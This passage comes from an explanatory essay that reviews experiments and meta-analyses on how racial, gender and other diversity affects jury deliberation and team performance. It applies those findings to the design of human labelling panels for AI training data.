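Each jury sat around a table, where its members could see one another, and first filled in a questionnaire. For half of the juries, it included questions about racism, such as how a suspect's race affects the way police treat them. The other juries answered general questions about violent crime. Everyone then watched a 30-minute summary of a real trial in which a Black man was accused of sexually assaulting White victims. Neither of the two victims who testified could identify the attacker's face, though one described a scar like the defendant's. Semen and hair from the scene were consistent with his but did not match definitively.

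Each person privately recorded a verdict and an estimate of how likely it was that the man had committed the crime. The jury was then filmed as it spent up to an hour trying to reach a unanimous verdict. Three coders, who did not know what Sommers expected of mixed juries, compared the recordings with a checklist of 46 facts from the trial. They noted who first raised each fact and who made statements that contradicted the trial evidence. The coders agreed closely, but they could see each jury's racial make-up, so their expectations may have influenced the scores.

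### More facts and fewer errors

The mixed juries talked for longer, covered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes about it:

| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion (minutes) | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts raised | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.14 | 7.28 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.36 | 2.43 |

Mixed juries deliberated longer than all-White juries, but the difference was statistically significant only after Sommers controlled for how evenly each jury was split before discussion. Evenly split juries usually take longer to agree, and the all-White juries were more evenly split, so initial disagreement can't explain the difference.

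Mixed and all-White juries corrected about the same share of their errors, although Sommers writes that mixed juries were also more likely to correct them. On average, mixed juries corrected about 2.8 of their 4.1 errors and all-White juries about 4.9 of their 7.3, which is about two-thirds in both cases. Fewer errors went uncorrected in mixed juries because their members made fewer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people in mixed groups take more care over what they say than that they check one another's statements more closely.

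The figures for individual members show where the improvement came from:

| Average per member | White, in mixed juries | Black, in mixed juries | White, in all-White juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts raised first | 5.27 | 4.70 | 4.32 |
| Factual errors | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| New race-related topics raised | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Mixed juries raised about 4.6 more facts than all-White ones. Their four White members each raised 0.95 more than members of all-White juries, which accounts for 3.8 of the difference, and the two Black members account for the other 0.8. All the jurors had watched the same video, and all but one of the facts on the checklist had nothing to do with race, so special knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence for the elaboration pathway in groups that discuss evidence and have to give an answer. But Black members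 raised more topics related to race, such as its role in police investigations, so the cognitive pathway probably operated too.

White members also reacted differently when someone mentioned racism. The subject came up in five all-White juries, and each time at least one person objected that it was irrelevant. It came up in nine mixed juries, and someone objected in only two. This comparison rests on only 14 juries. In one all-White jury, a man began to describe the White judge and the White prosecutor, and another told him, "Don't go there." An objection of this kind can stop a line of argument before anyone has examined it. Members of mixed juries did not report more conflict than members of all-White ones.

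### Opinions that shifted before the discussion

Before deliberation, 50.5% of White participants in all-White juries privately voted "guilty", compared with 33.8% of White participants in mixed juries and 23.3% of Black participants. Sharing information can't have caused the gap between the two groups of White participants, because they hadn't yet discussed the case and knew only who would be deliberating with them.

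Sommers suggests that the presence of Black members reminded White participants of their wish to avoid prejudice, or made them expect to have to justify their verdict to a mixed group. He didn't measure either effect, and he acknowledges that the White participants may simply have wanted the group's approval.

The questions about racism reduced the share of guilty votes from 47.1% to 34.4%, but had no reliable effect on how many facts a jury raised or how many errors it made. This suggests that the mixed groups did more than remind people of racism. With only 29 juries, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the questions on discussion.

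The early shift complicates any test of a labelling panel. If members know who else is on the panel when they record their first labels, its make-up may already have influenced those labels. Comparing them with the label the panel agrees on is a natural way to measure what discussion adds, but it will miss that part of the make-up's effect. To capture it, an organiser would have to collect some labels before telling members who else is on the panel.

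### Accurate facts and a correct verdict

Sommers could count factual errors because the video recorded what the witnesses had said. He had no comparable record of whether the defendant was guilty, so the verdict had no reference label. If the man was innocent, about 66% of the White participants in mixed juries were right before the discussion, compared with about 50% of those in all-White juries. If he was guilty, about 34% and 51% were right, respectively. We can't tell from the experiment whether the mixed juries' leniency made them more accurate or less.

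Even with such a record, a "correct" verdict could mean one that matches what happened or one that follows from the evidence under the rule of reasonable doubt. A jury that acquits a guilty man on weak evidence is correct only in the second sense. Labelling guidelines can create the same ambiguity, for instance by telling graders to mark an X-ray as healthy unless they can see a definite sign of disease.

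Getting the facts right also doesn't guarantee the right answer. Sommers counted all errors equally, but an error matters only if it affects the decision.

Only one of the 29 juries, an all-White one, convicted the defendant, while the others acquitted him or failed to agree within the hour. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision making, study finds* (2006), the psychologist Joachim Krueger objected that Sommers made too much of the discussions when the outcomes did not differ. The objection matters for labelling, because usually only the panel's answer reaches the dataset. But with a single conviction, the experiment had almost no chance of revealing a difference in outcomes, so it doesn't show that the better discussions were useless.

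The psychologists Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera came closer to testing accuracy by varying the strength of the evidence. Bergold describes their two studies, published in 2022, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). In the first, 433 Black and White members of the public watched a mock trial with either a strong or a weak case against the defendant, then deliberated in juries of four to seven. If mixed juries judge evidence better, the strength of the case should affect their verdicts more than it affects the verdicts of uniform juries.

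Mixed juries did no better than homogeneous ones at matching their verdicts to the strength of the case. Both kinds did this well, which may mean that the difference between strong and weak cases was easy to see and left little room for improvement. But the mixed juries reasoned at a more advanced level. For example, their members were more likely to point out a contradiction in someone's account than merely to repeat a detail of it. In the dissertation behind this work, *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations* (2017), Bergold reports that both minority and majority members contributed more, and better, in mixed juries. In Sommers's earlier experiment, the change was clearest among White members.

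In the second study, Bergold and Kovera created the social difference by having 329 students play a game with Monopoly money that left some feeling richer and more powerful than others. They then formed juries that were either mixed or uniform. Members of the mixed juries again contributed more high-quality reasoning. Status gained in a game can hardly bring relevant knowledge, so this supports the elaboration pathway. The mixed juries were also more likely to acquit than juries made up only of the poorer players, but again there was no way to tell which verdicts were right.

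A computer simulation avoids the difficulty of not knowing the correct verdict, because its designers fix it in advance. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* uses one, on the grounds that conceptual, practical and ethical obstacles severely limit direct experiments. In the simulation, equal representation of social groups can make juries more accurate when the groups have access to different information, and limiting communication between the groups can also help. The first result depends on differences in what the groups know, so it illustrates the cognitive pathway but doesn't show that mixed groups discuss better.

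### Does race have to be relevant?

All of Sommers's juries judged a Black man accused of attacking White people. If mixed groups take more care only when race is at issue, a mixed panel might improve the labelling of racist messages but not of X-rays.

Some later evidence suggests the same. In *Cognitive Effects of Racial Diversity*, Mahoney, Sommers and Warp report two experiments in which White participants expected to discuss a topic in a group. When the topic was related to race, those expecting a mixed group understood the background reading better than those expecting an all-White one. The second experiment traced this partly to participants thinking more about race when they expected a mixed group. When the topic was unrelated to race, the expected make-up of the group had no such effect.

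Peter-Hagene (2019), in *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, varied the defendant's race as well as the jury's make-up. Each jury of six included two confederates, both White or both Black. When the defendant was Black, jurors in the mixed juries discussed more case facts than those in the all-White juries. When the defendant was White, the difference was not statistically significant. That alone doesn't prove the two effects differ, because a real but smaller effect could fall short of significance.

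All-White juries in the same experiment discussed fewer facts about a Black defendant than about a White one, but this gap was not significant in mixed juries. Mixed juries may therefore have avoided a lack of care that all-White juries showed only towards Black defendants. If labelling panels behave similarly, a mixed panel would help most with items written by or about people whom a uniform panel takes less seriously.

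Two other results count against a simple rule that race must be relevant. Sommers's pretrial questions drew attention to racism, but the jury's make-up had about the same effects with or without them. In *Racial diversity and group decision-making in a mock jury experiment*, Hakstian, Evett and colleagues (2022) showed 30 mock juries the trial where race mattered most, a lawsuit over racial discrimination in a shop. Fifteen juries had two Black members and the other 15 had none, though some of these included Latino members. The juries with Black members did not talk for longer or consider more facts, but they were more likely to side with the customer and awarded more compensation.

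Perhaps a lawsuit about discrimination puts everyone on guard against prejudice, so a mixed jury has little to add. This fits earlier research by Sommers and Phoebe Ellsworth, who found that White mock jurors judged a Black defendant more harshly than a White one mainly when the trial did not raise race openly. If so, however, Sommers's questions about racism should have shrunk the advantage of his mixed juries, and they didn't. Chance is another possible explanation. Even if the true gap in case facts were as large as the one Sommers measured, an experiment with 15 juries of each kind would detect it only about 60% of the time. The closest repeat of his experiment therefore weakens the finding on case facts but doesn't refute it.

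The early shift in opinion has not been found consistently either. In Peter-Hagene's experiment, jurors were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the White one, both before and after discussion, and the jury's make-up did not affect this.

### Who speaks, and who is heard

Larger experiments suggest that a mixed jury may not use everything its minority members think. In *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg analysed 407 groups of six who had to agree on how heavily to punish companies for harming ordinary people. Each group's racial make-up was random. White members spoke for longer than members of colour and mentioned their own preferences more often. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for education, income and initial preferences. It was no smaller in groups with two members of colour than in groups with one, so adding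 a second minority member, as Sommers did, may not be enough to give both an equal say.

Members who disagreed with their group were also more likely to have others adopt their preferences if they were White. In *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024) studied 449 such juries with 2,694 members. The number of people of colour on a jury affected members' private opinions more than the group's decision, because dissenters of colour had less influence than White dissenters. A labelling panel that behaved like this would lose some of the benefit of its diversity when it recorded a single agreed label. Developers could recover part of that benefit by also collecting each member's private answer after the discussion.

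Members of mixed juries may also be more guarded. According to *Racially Diverse Juries Promote Self-Monitoring Efforts During Jury Deliberation*, mock jurors in mixed groups used fewer words than those in all-White groups but took longer to develop their responses, which probably reflects both social anxiety and care. So the length of a discussion is a poor guide to how much a panel has shared. Peter-Hagene found that jurors were more mentally tired after deliberating in a mixed jury, though their tiredness was unrelated to how well they had deliberated. Tiredness might matter more for a panel that discusses items all day.

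Discussion can also strengthen a leaning that members already share. In *Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* (2021), 822 people in 144 juries judged either a Black or a White defendant. The odds that a juror would convict before discussion were 1.54 times as high for the White defendant, and the odds that a jury would convict after discussion were 2.91 times as high. Much of this increase could have occurred without anyone changing their mind. If 60% of jurors would convict the White defendant and 49% the Black one, a majority vote among five of them would by itself raise the ratio to about 2.3. A panel's label can therefore reflect a shared bias more strongly than its members' separate answers do.

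### Real trials

Volunteers in a mock trial know that researchers are watching and that nobody will go to prison, so real trials are an important check. But comparing the verdicts of real mixed and all-White juries is misleading, because lawyers help to choose the jurors. Elder and colleagues point out that lawyers often remove people of colour in the cases where they expect them to change the outcome.

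Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson avoided this problem in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), a study of felony trials in Florida between 2000 and 2010. They compared trials by the racial make-up of the pool from which lawyers selected the jury, because it varied from day to day largely by chance. When the pool was all White, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. When it included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared.

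This is much stronger evidence than the mock trials that a group's make-up can change real decisions. It also shows that mock jurors may not behave like real ones, as those in two of these experiments were more lenient towards Black defendants than White ones. But the study compares outcomes, not discussions, so it can't show whether the juries shared more information, felt freer to disagree or held different opinions from the start.

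It also can't show that the verdicts became more accurate. Equal conviction rates are a reason to think that defendants' race no longer affected the outcome, but the rates would also be equal if juries made as many mistakes about Black defendants as about White ones. The gap could have closed because juries convicted fewer innocent Black defendants, acquitted more guilty ones or convicted more White defendants, and a record of verdicts doesn't show which decisions were correct.

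## When differences block the exchange

In the larger mock-jury studies, members of colour spoke for less time than White members and changed fewer minds, so those juries may not have used everything their members knew. Visible differences can prompt people to explain themselves and check their facts, but can also make them stop talking or listening.

### One difference, two effects

In 2004 the psychologists van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan proposed the *categorization-elaboration model* to explain both effects. In the model, any difference can help or disrupt a group, whereas researchers had often treated some differences, such as training, as useful and others, such as ethnicity, as disruptive. Suppose A and B come from one country and C from another, and the three label the message about the lovely weekend together. C's nationality may prompt A and B to explain the gang's phrase and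 ask what she has noticed. It may also lead them to think of the panel as "us" and "her", which is social categorization.

In the model, the damage comes from *intergroup bias*, or favouring one's own side, rather than from categorization alone. Homan, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2006) explain in *Bridging Faultlines by Valuing Diversity* that people who divide a group this way tend to trust and cooperate with the other side less, and to communicate less. C may then keep quiet about the account's earlier threat, or A and B may hear about it and ignore it. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* cites a finding by Van Swol and colleagues that people take less advice from members of another group than from members of their own.

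This bias can wipe out the gain from expected difference. In the earlier example, expected difference raised the chance that all three private clues come up from 2.7% to 21.6%. If A and B dismiss C's clue half the time, the chance that they take all three into account is 10.8%. If the division makes everyone guarded, so that each member mentions a private clue only a fifth of the time, all three come up in 0.8% of cases, which leaves the mixed panel worse off than the uniform one.

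According to the model, people are more likely to sort their colleagues by a social difference if it comes readily to mind, divides the group neatly and seems to explain who thinks what. Bias follows mainly when one side feels that the other threatens its standing. Three specialists reading X-rays may never think about nationality, but it will come up constantly on a panel that labels insults against immigrants, and members may attribute every disagreement to it. Members' backgrounds are also most likely to give them useful knowledge about such items, so the panels that could gain most from mixing may be the most likely to divide.

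The gain also depends on the task. *If it doesn't help, it doesn't hurt?* (van Dijk, Meyer and van Engen, 2018) cites one study in which elaboration improved performance only when members held different facts, and another in which it helped diverse teams only in turbulent conditions. A panel labelling clear X-rays has little to elaborate, so it could suffer from a division without gaining anything from elaboration.

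### Telling groups that differences are useful

Homan and colleagues tested whether a divided group can still use what its members know. They put 184 students at the University of Amsterdam into 46 groups of two men and two women. To make the division between the sexes as sharp as possible, they gave everyone a fake personality test, told the men they had an "M" personality and the women an "F" personality, and seated the men across a table from the women.

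Each group had 30 minutes to list useful things to take into a desert, and scored more for items that survival experts ranked highly. A compass earned only one point out of 12, because the background notes made clear that people stranded in a desert should not walk. The notes contained twelve kinds of information, and in some groups everyone received all twelve. In the others, everyone received the same four, the women received four more, and the men received a different four.

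Before the task, some groups read that, according to research, mixed-gender groups make better decisions and enjoy working together more. The rest read the opposite. Coders who did not know which groups had split information watched the recordings and scored how thoroughly each group discussed and used the eight items that could be split. An item scored 0 if nobody mentioned it, 2 if somebody only nodded or said "OK", 3 if somebody asked about it, and 5 if another member combined it with a further unshared item. In the earlier example of the dust on the lens, B's nod would score 2, and opening the second photograph would deserve a higher score.

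When the information was split, groups that had read a message in favour of diversity elaborated more and produced better lists than groups that had read one in favour of similarity. When everybody had all the information, the message made no difference to performance. So the division between men and women didn't have to stop them from pooling what they knew.

No group in the experiment read a neutral message, so the praise of diversity may have helped or the praise of similarity may have done harm. The experiment had no single-gender groups either, so it can't show that mixing men and women was an advantage. Each condition had only about a dozen groups. The men also knew different things from the women, so participants who expected the other gender to have new facts were right. On most labelling panels, identity is a much poorer guide to who knows what.

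An instruction about the task itself may have a similar effect. Kooij-de Bode, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2008), in *Ethnic Diversity and Distributed Information in Group Decision Making*, studied 63 groups, some ethnically mixed and others uniform. They either split the information among a group's members or gave all of it to everyone, and told some groups how important it was to integrate it. When the information was split, the instruction helped the mixed groups more than the uniform ones. When everyone had all the information, neither the instruction nor the ethnic mix affected the decisions.

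The coded amount of elaboration accounted for these effects, as it did for decision quality in all three experiments of Kooij-de Bode (2007), *Distributed Information and Group Decision-Making*. Mixed groups benefited more from the instruction than uniform ones, but they may only have caught up with them. For a labelling panel, the safer conclusion is that a mixed group has a greater need than a uniform one for a clear request to combine its facts. Stasser and Titus gave their students only a general warning that others might have different information, and this was not enough.

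Some minorities may also find it harder than others to be heard. Subasi et al. (2020) varied the nationalities in each team and whether members had to account for how they worked. They concluded that researchers should distinguish between minorities of different status, and that the elaboration of split information helped to explain the results. Counting the foreigners on a panel misses these differences in status.

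### When several differences line up

A *faultline* is a division that appears when several differences coincide. Suppose two panels of four label a chatbot's replies to patients:

| Member | Panel with a faultline | Panel with crossed differences |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man, doctor, city | Man, doctor, city |
| B | Man, doctor, city | Man, nurse, village |
| C | Woman, nurse, village | Woman, doctor, village |
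| D | Woman, nurse, village | Woman, nurse, city |

Both panels have two men and two women, two doctors and two nurses, and two people from the city and two from a village, so a simple count would rate them equally diverse. A common measure of a faultline's strength splits the members into two subgroups and calculates the share of all their differences that lies between the subgroups rather than within them, using the split that makes this share largest. In the panel with the faultline, the share is 100%, because A and B are identical on all three characteristics and so are C and D. In the crossed panel, splitting by gender leaves a doctor and a nurse, and a city-dweller and a villager, on each side, so the share is a third. No other split makes it larger.

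On the first panel, a disagreement about whether a reply is too blunt could easily set men against women, doctors against nurses and city people against villagers at once. On the crossed panel, anyone who disagrees with C still has something in common with her.

Researchers call a faultline *dormant* when it appears only in the list of members' characteristics, and *activated* when members feel divided into subgroups. Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues combined 168 studies of 24,953 teams in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*. Teams with stronger dormant faultlines had more conflict and were more likely to feel divided, especially when the faultlines followed demographic characteristics. Overall, dormant faultlines had no direct relation to performance or satisfaction, and the harm to elaboration and performance came through activation.

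Once Thatcher and colleagues accounted for whether faultlines were activated, dormant faultlines were associated with *more* elaboration. This roughly matches the categorization-elaboration model, which predicts that the same differences help a group when its members don't feel divided and hurt it when they do. The studies can't establish that this is the cause, though, because teams that have a faultline but don't feel divided may have better leaders, who may also get people to share information.

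Dormant faultlines were associated with worse performance in laboratory studies and in teams other than company boards and top management. Labelling panels are more like those teams than like boards. An organiser can at least avoid the strongest faultlines by not recruiting all of a panel's women from one profession or all of its foreign members from one employer.

### Listening to the wrong member

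Even a panel that talks freely can go wrong if its members misjudge who knows most. Van Dijk and colleagues studied this in 97 newly formed, mixed-gender teams of four at the University of Zurich. About half worked on maths problems and the rest on problems that test emotional intelligence. Participants in a separate trial had expected men to do better at maths and women at emotional intelligence, so the two tasks carried opposite gender stereotypes.

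Each member first worked alone for ten minutes, which gave the researchers a measure of actual ability. Members then rated their teammates' competence from 0 to 100 before the team worked together for 30 minutes. They had little information to base the ratings on, and the ratings were poor. The rank order of the ratings had an average correlation of 0.17 with the order of actual ability. This means that teams put any two members in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

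The ratings still affected how long members spoke. Between two members of equal ability, the one with the highest rating in the study would be expected to speak about the task for 92 seconds longer than the one with the lowest. The average member spoke for just under four minutes.

Among teams whose members badly misjudged one another, those that talked more about the task did worse (slope −0.28, *p* = 0.05). Among teams with more accurate ratings, the amount of talk made no reliable difference. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that discussion can harm a team by giving more influence to people who only seem competent. The result is more credible because teams were scored on how they did on the problems rather than on anyone's impression of them.

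The evidence is thin. The slope only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and the harm was clear only in teams that had ranked about two-thirds of their pairs the wrong way round. Teams may also have talked more because they were struggling, although that wouldn't explain why the pattern depended on how well members judged one another. The researchers measured elaboration by counting remarks about the task, which doesn't show whether anyone combined facts. Most of the problems probably needed one capable person more than pooled knowledge.

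A labelling panel can be in the same position. If one of three graders can read a difficult image and the other two defer to someone else, discussion will turn a split vote into agreement on the wrong label. Without discussion, the vote would at least have recorded the disagreement.

Van Dijk and colleagues also gave their teams messages praising either mixed or single-gender teams, similar to those Homan and colleagues had used. The messages convinced the participants but did not reduce the harm from misjudged competence. That makes sense, since people can believe that men and women work well together without knowing which member is good at maths.

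Farley, Dawson and colleagues (2022), in *Does International Status Affect Competence Ratings in Newly Formed Multinational Teams?*, note that people from abroad often seem less competent to their teammates than locals do, which is a concern for panels with members from several countries. Feedback may help. Coll, Bain and colleagues, in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, found that accurate feedback made people better at identifying who had expertise, but that groups suffered when they received feedback on performance and the worst performer then got the power to decide. If an organiser tells three radiologists how accurate each of them is and then gives the least accurate the casting vote, the panel may do worse than it would have without the feedback.

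### A newcomer with the answer

Teams sometimes overlook a member because that person is new. In the pilot-hiring experiment by Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West (Communications Psychology, June 2026), two members of each team spent five minutes alone discussing what makes a good airline pilot before a newcomer joined them. The 370 teams chose the right applicant 28.7% of the time when one of the original pair held the crucial facts and 15% of the time when the newcomer did.

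Silicon Canals describes a task in which the notes given to every team member made one of four applicants look the weakest, while extra notes given to only one member made him clearly the best. In a trial with 159 people, those who had all the notes preferred him 75% of the time. Teams with an informed newcomer did worse than the 25% expected from picking at random.

The researchers also told each participant that they had scored in either the 40th or the 80th percentile, assigned at random, on a made-up test of insight into people. Teams chose correctly 23.5% of the time when a high scorer held the notes and 16% when a low scorer did, but this gap could be due to chance. A good reputation might have helped a little, but it did not remove the disadvantage of being new.

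This experiment was large for the field, but the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Every team had the five-minute chat, so the results can't show that the chat created the division. Each team had only one newcomer, who may have suffered from being outnumbered. The result is about joining late, and the researchers did not study differences of ethnicity or nationality.

It is also hard to reconcile with the 2004 experiment by Phillips and colleagues, in which groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did better when the stranger held the unique facts. Perhaps the acquaintances expected a stranger to know something different, whereas the pair in the chatroom thought they had already worked out what a good pilot needs before the newcomer arrived. If so, panels should let new members in before discussing the guidelines. Talking face to face rather than typing could also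 explain the difference, and neither experiment can separate the two explanations.

### Do the gains depend on unfairness?

Intergroup bias harms both the outsider and the panel, but a panel may sometimes benefit from treating its members unfairly. Steel and colleagues develop this worry by comparing the elaboration pathway with an ideal of the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that a scientific community is objective only if its qualified members share intellectual authority equally. Under this ideal, people should judge a claim by its content, and by the speaker's identity only where identity is a sign of expertise. They may trust an astronomer over an anthropologist about dark matter, but not a male astronomer over a female one.

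Both main explanations of the elaboration pathway conflict with this ideal, because expected difference relies on a stereotype and in-group trust leads people to give an outsider less credit for the same evidence. Steel and colleagues conclude that some of the benefits of diversity may depend on injustice, so a group that became fairer might lose them. They don't recommend preserving the injustice, but they warn that the accuracy and justice arguments for diversity can diverge.

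One reply is that the main fault is trusting insiders too much, and that mixing the group reduces it. In the earlier example, C put A's accuracy at 90% and the outsider D's at 55%, when all three were right 70% of the time. In a fair panel, C would trust A and D equally. If she put both at 70%, she would regard any disagreement as an even bet and have good reason to look at the evidence. If she put both at 90%, she would give in to whoever contradicted her. So equal trust protects accuracy only if it is also well-founded.

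If everyone trusted their colleagues exactly as much as they deserved, uniform panels would become as careful as mixed ones. Mixed panels would lose their advantage, which would weaken the accuracy argument for diversity, but nobody's labels would get worse.

Steel and colleagues point out that people who hide their disagreement because they expect their own group to reject it suffer what the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls *testimonial smothering*. Mixed groups can also reduce this injustice when an outsider's presence makes it easier for an insider to disagree, and the panel gains as a result.

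It is harder to deal with the stereotypes behind members' expectations of difference. An organiser could give members facts instead, such as that C has worked with this clinic's cameras and B grew up near the gang. Members would then expect different knowledge because they had evidence of it. This might work, since Homan and colleagues found that groups shared more when they saw a reason to value one another's contributions. But the experiments on mixed groups did not measure accuracy after removing members' stereotypes, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain.

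Another reason to include people from many backgrounds, whether or not they make the labels more accurate, is that the system's errors will affect them. If a fairer panel turned out slightly less accurate, its organiser would have to weigh that loss against fairness.

### Who bears the cost of the discomfort

Members of mixed groups often enjoy the work less, as the fraternity and sorority experiment showed. Steel and colleagues suggest that some of this friction comes from unfair treatment that uniform groups never have to notice. An all-male group, for example, has no women to treat differently from men. On this view, the discomfort comes partly from discovering a problem that already existed.

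Members may not share that burden equally. An insider may feel awkward about agreeing with an outsider, but the outsider may have to prove her competence, defend claims that others accept from one another, and watch the panel ignore what she knows. In the experiment by Phlegar and colleagues, newcomers who held the crucial notes reported more conflict over the task than newcomers who didn't. Among people without the notes, though, original members reported more conflict than newcomers did.

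The imbalance grows when an organiser wants every panel to be mixed but has few minority labellers. Suppose 30 people staff 100 panels of three, five of the 30 belong to a minority, and each panel must include exactly one of them. Each minority labeller then sits on 20 panels, and each of the other 25 sits on eight. The minority labellers are also always the only members of their group on a panel, which never happens to the others. If the mere presence of an outsider makes the rest of the panel more careful, the developer gets better labels by putting extra strain on these five people, and an equal fee per item does not compensate them for it.

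## What the meta-analyses find about diversity, elaboration and performance

Most of the experiments on hidden profiles, newcomers and mock juries lasted about an hour and involved students or volunteers. To find out whether mixed teams also do better in ordinary work, we need meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. Some measure how well diverse teams perform, and others whether those teams elaborate information more.

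### Correlations close to zero

The broadest of these meta-analyses, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), is a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data. They searched in 13 languages, asked 579 other researchers for further results, and gathered 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. Each effect size is a correlation between how much teams varied on some characteristic and how well they performed.

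Their demographic category covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, and nationality, so it roughly matches sociocultural diversity. Their job-related category covers professional function and length of service, and their cognitive category covers education, values, personality and intelligence.

| Kind of diversity | Effect sizes | Average correlation with performance | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
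| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |

The correlation between demographic diversity and performance is 0.014. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with demographic diversity, which is 0.02%. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better 50.4% of the time. For job-related diversity, the figure is 51.3%. A study would need about 40,000 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.014.

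Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter. At 0.1, the bet would win 53% of the time. They accept that this threshold is a matter of judgement, but all three averages fell clearly below it. The average for demographic diversity was also clearly below 0.05 and barely distinguishable from zero, and it lost statistical significance when they left out 23 papers that automatic checks had flagged for reporting errors.

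The correlations vary widely around the averages. The 80% credibility interval is the range that should contain 80% of the true correlations, so it measures how much results differ between comparisons, not how uncertain the average is. If the true correlations for demographic diversity follow a bell curve of that width, more diverse teams do noticeably better in about 28% of comparisons (correlations above 0.1) and noticeably worse in about 22% (correlations below −0.1).

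The full set of results gives little support to the idea that diversity improves performance in the right workplaces. About 92% of the variation lay between different effects within the same sample, and less than 2% lay between samples. For example, the same teams might show a positive correlation between gender mix and sales, and a negative one between age mix and customer ratings.

Researchers have long hoped that context would explain why effects vary between studies. Joshi and Roh (2009), in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, found very small effects in 39 studies of 8,757 teams, and these doubled or tripled when the analysis allowed for industry, occupation and type of team. But the average correlation for gender, ethnic and age diversity was only −0.03, so even a tripled effect would be smaller than 0.1 in size. In Wallrich and colleagues' larger dataset, none of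 the explanations they had planned to test accounted for even 5% of the variation.

One of those explanations was task difficulty. Wallrich and colleagues graded complexity by how much education or expertise a task requires, and expected diversity to help more on complex tasks. Cognitive and job-related diversity did, but demographic diversity did not. Even on complex tasks, the correlations for cognitive and job-related diversity stayed below 0.1. The results for creative work were similar. This pattern fits the cognitive pathway, since difficult work benefits from a wider range of knowledge. If social difference alone made teams think harder, and thinking harder helped most on difficult tasks, the correlation for demographic diversity should have risen as well.

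The published record may also be too favourable to diversity. For demographic diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimated that only about a third of the significant negative correlations they would expect had been published, though the figure could be anywhere from 13% to 73%. Articles that set out to test the link between diversity and performance also reported stronger correlations than articles that only listed it among their background statistics. Readers mostly see the first kind, so they are likely to overestimate the link.

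### When raters know who is on the team

In *Defying conventional wisdom*, a meta-analysis of 146 studies, van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg (2012) argued that biased ratings could explain the earlier view that job-related diversity helped teams and demographic diversity harmed them. Demographic diversity had a correlation of −0.05 with rated team performance, but no reliable link with objective measures, which a rater's knowledge of the team cannot influence. They had fewer objective results, so they could have missed a weak link.

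Wallrich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,547 objective effect sizes. The correlation with performance rose from 0.014 to 0.025 for demographic diversity, fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for job-related diversity and stayed at 0.020 for cognitive diversity, so all three were similar and close to zero. The freely available manuscript gives the figures for demographic diversity as 0.25 and 0.14, but this is a misprint, since the confidence interval printed beside 0.25 runs from 0.010 to 0.037.

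This fits the experiment with identical transcripts, whose readers saw more conflict in a racially mixed team. A manager who expects a mixed team to struggle may give it a lower score for the same work. This bias could explain why earlier meta-analyses found that demographic diversity harms performance. It can't be hiding a large benefit, because with a correlation of 0.025 on objective measures, a bet on the more diverse of two teams would win only 50.8% of the time.

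### Do mixed teams elaborate more?

The correlation could be near zero even if the elaboration pathway is strong. In the simplified sum used earlier, *k* + *e* − *c*, a large gain from elaboration (*e*) and a large loss of cohesion (*c*) would cancel out, giving the same total as if both were small. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure what happens inside the teams.

Traylor, Dinh and colleagues (2024) meta-analysed 406 effects from 38,304 teams. Following the categorization-elaboration model, they expected demographic diversity to increase both social categorization, a predicted drawback, and information elaboration, the predicted benefit. They found more social categorization in diverse teams, but no support for a link between diversity and elaboration. The team's level of education, occupation and industry all affected the results, but they affected social categorization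 more than elaboration.

Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, tested the idea of cancelling effects directly. They combined 218 non-experimental studies of 37,192 teams in a path model, a set of equations that estimates each link in a causal chain while holding the others constant. In their model, diversity affects social categorization and elaboration, which in turn affect performance. The only statistically significant link from diversity was between ethnic diversity and elaboration. It was slightly negative (−0.07), the opposite of the predicted direction.

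The simple correlations with elaboration show how little evidence there is for each kind of diversity:

| Diversity in | Studies | Teams | Correlation with elaboration | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 13 | 983 | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.07 |
| Age | 12 | 750 | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 389 | −0.07 | −0.21 to 0.07 |

The negative result for ethnicity comes from only seven studies, and its interval includes zero, so it isn't good evidence that ethnically mixed teams exchange less information. But the upper ends of the intervals do limit how large the benefit of diversity could be. Teams that elaborated more performed better, with a correlation of 0.34 for rated performance and 0.27 for objective measures. If diversity improved performance only through elaboration, multiplying these correlations by the highest value in the table, 0.08, would give a correlation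 between diversity and performance of 0.02 to 0.03. That is about as large as the one Wallrich and colleagues found with objective measures.

Reineke and colleagues found no reliable link between diversity and social categorization either, with correlations of 0.00 for gender, 0.05 for age and 0.06 for ethnicity. Traylor and colleagues got a different result, possibly because the two teams included different studies or counted different things as categorization. But neither meta-analysis found a large gain in elaboration that a loss of cohesion could be offsetting.

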